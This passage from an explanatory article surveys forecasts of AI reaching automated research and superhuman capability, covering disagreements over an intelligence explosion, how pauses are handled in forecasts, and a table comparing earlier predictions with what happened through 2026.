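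Tadepalli points out that METR's findings provide no evidence about this step. People who expect a long wait mostly think the obstacle will be outside AI research, for example in collecting data on other kinds of work. The speed-up in Anthropic's research is no reason for someone who believed that before November to change their mind. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, holds a related view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. Of these views, his is the closest to levelling off, with AI crossing a narrow threshold soon and perhaps never crossing the general one.

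Erdil considers it unlikely that AI could keep improving AI through many factors of ten with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data. Even an explosion of this kind would eventually level off, so the dispute is over whether software alone can produce that much improvement first.

Forecasters mainly account for pauses by making their estimates conditional on there being none. The AI Futures Project and Christiano give the chance of arrival if nobody slows down. The overall chance also depends on how likely a slowdown is. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 35% (0.5 × 0.7).

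The condition also makes the forecast harder to score, because if governments paused AI development in spring 2027 and SAR didn't appear, nobody could say whether the forecast had been right. The AI Futures Project would welcome such a pause. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. A delay such as Anthropic's six weeks would matter much less, because the group estimates its effect at a few days.

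None of these forecasts includes oscillation. Each milestone is a level that AI either reaches or doesn't, with no rule for capability that is reached and then lost. This simplification is reasonable for the capability of the best existing model, because few restraints can lower it. It is less safe for milestones that depend on how much work AI does, such as full automation, because that amount could fall if chips became scarce.

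### How earlier forecasts fared

Past forecasts offer a rough check on these. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

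| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
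| First solution of a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest miss. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was off by 28 years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

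Todd gives two reasons for getting the test scores wrong. First, AI progress sped up in 2024 and the faster trend continued, but Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd assumed that a score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress at that stage looks more like a doubling from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes came from misreading a trend and can be explained without an intelligence explosion.

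Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasts were therefore close, but the larger errors were underestimates.

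This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that put SAR far in the future just because such things usually take longer than expected. It is weaker support for the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate of the earlier forecasts, but when the group checked in August, events had moved only 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 also looks too high now.

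Almost all the scored questions concerned tests or revenue, where progress could continue along a trend. Nobody can yet score forecasts of the jump from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. On the few questions about wider effects, most forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026, and so far there has been none.
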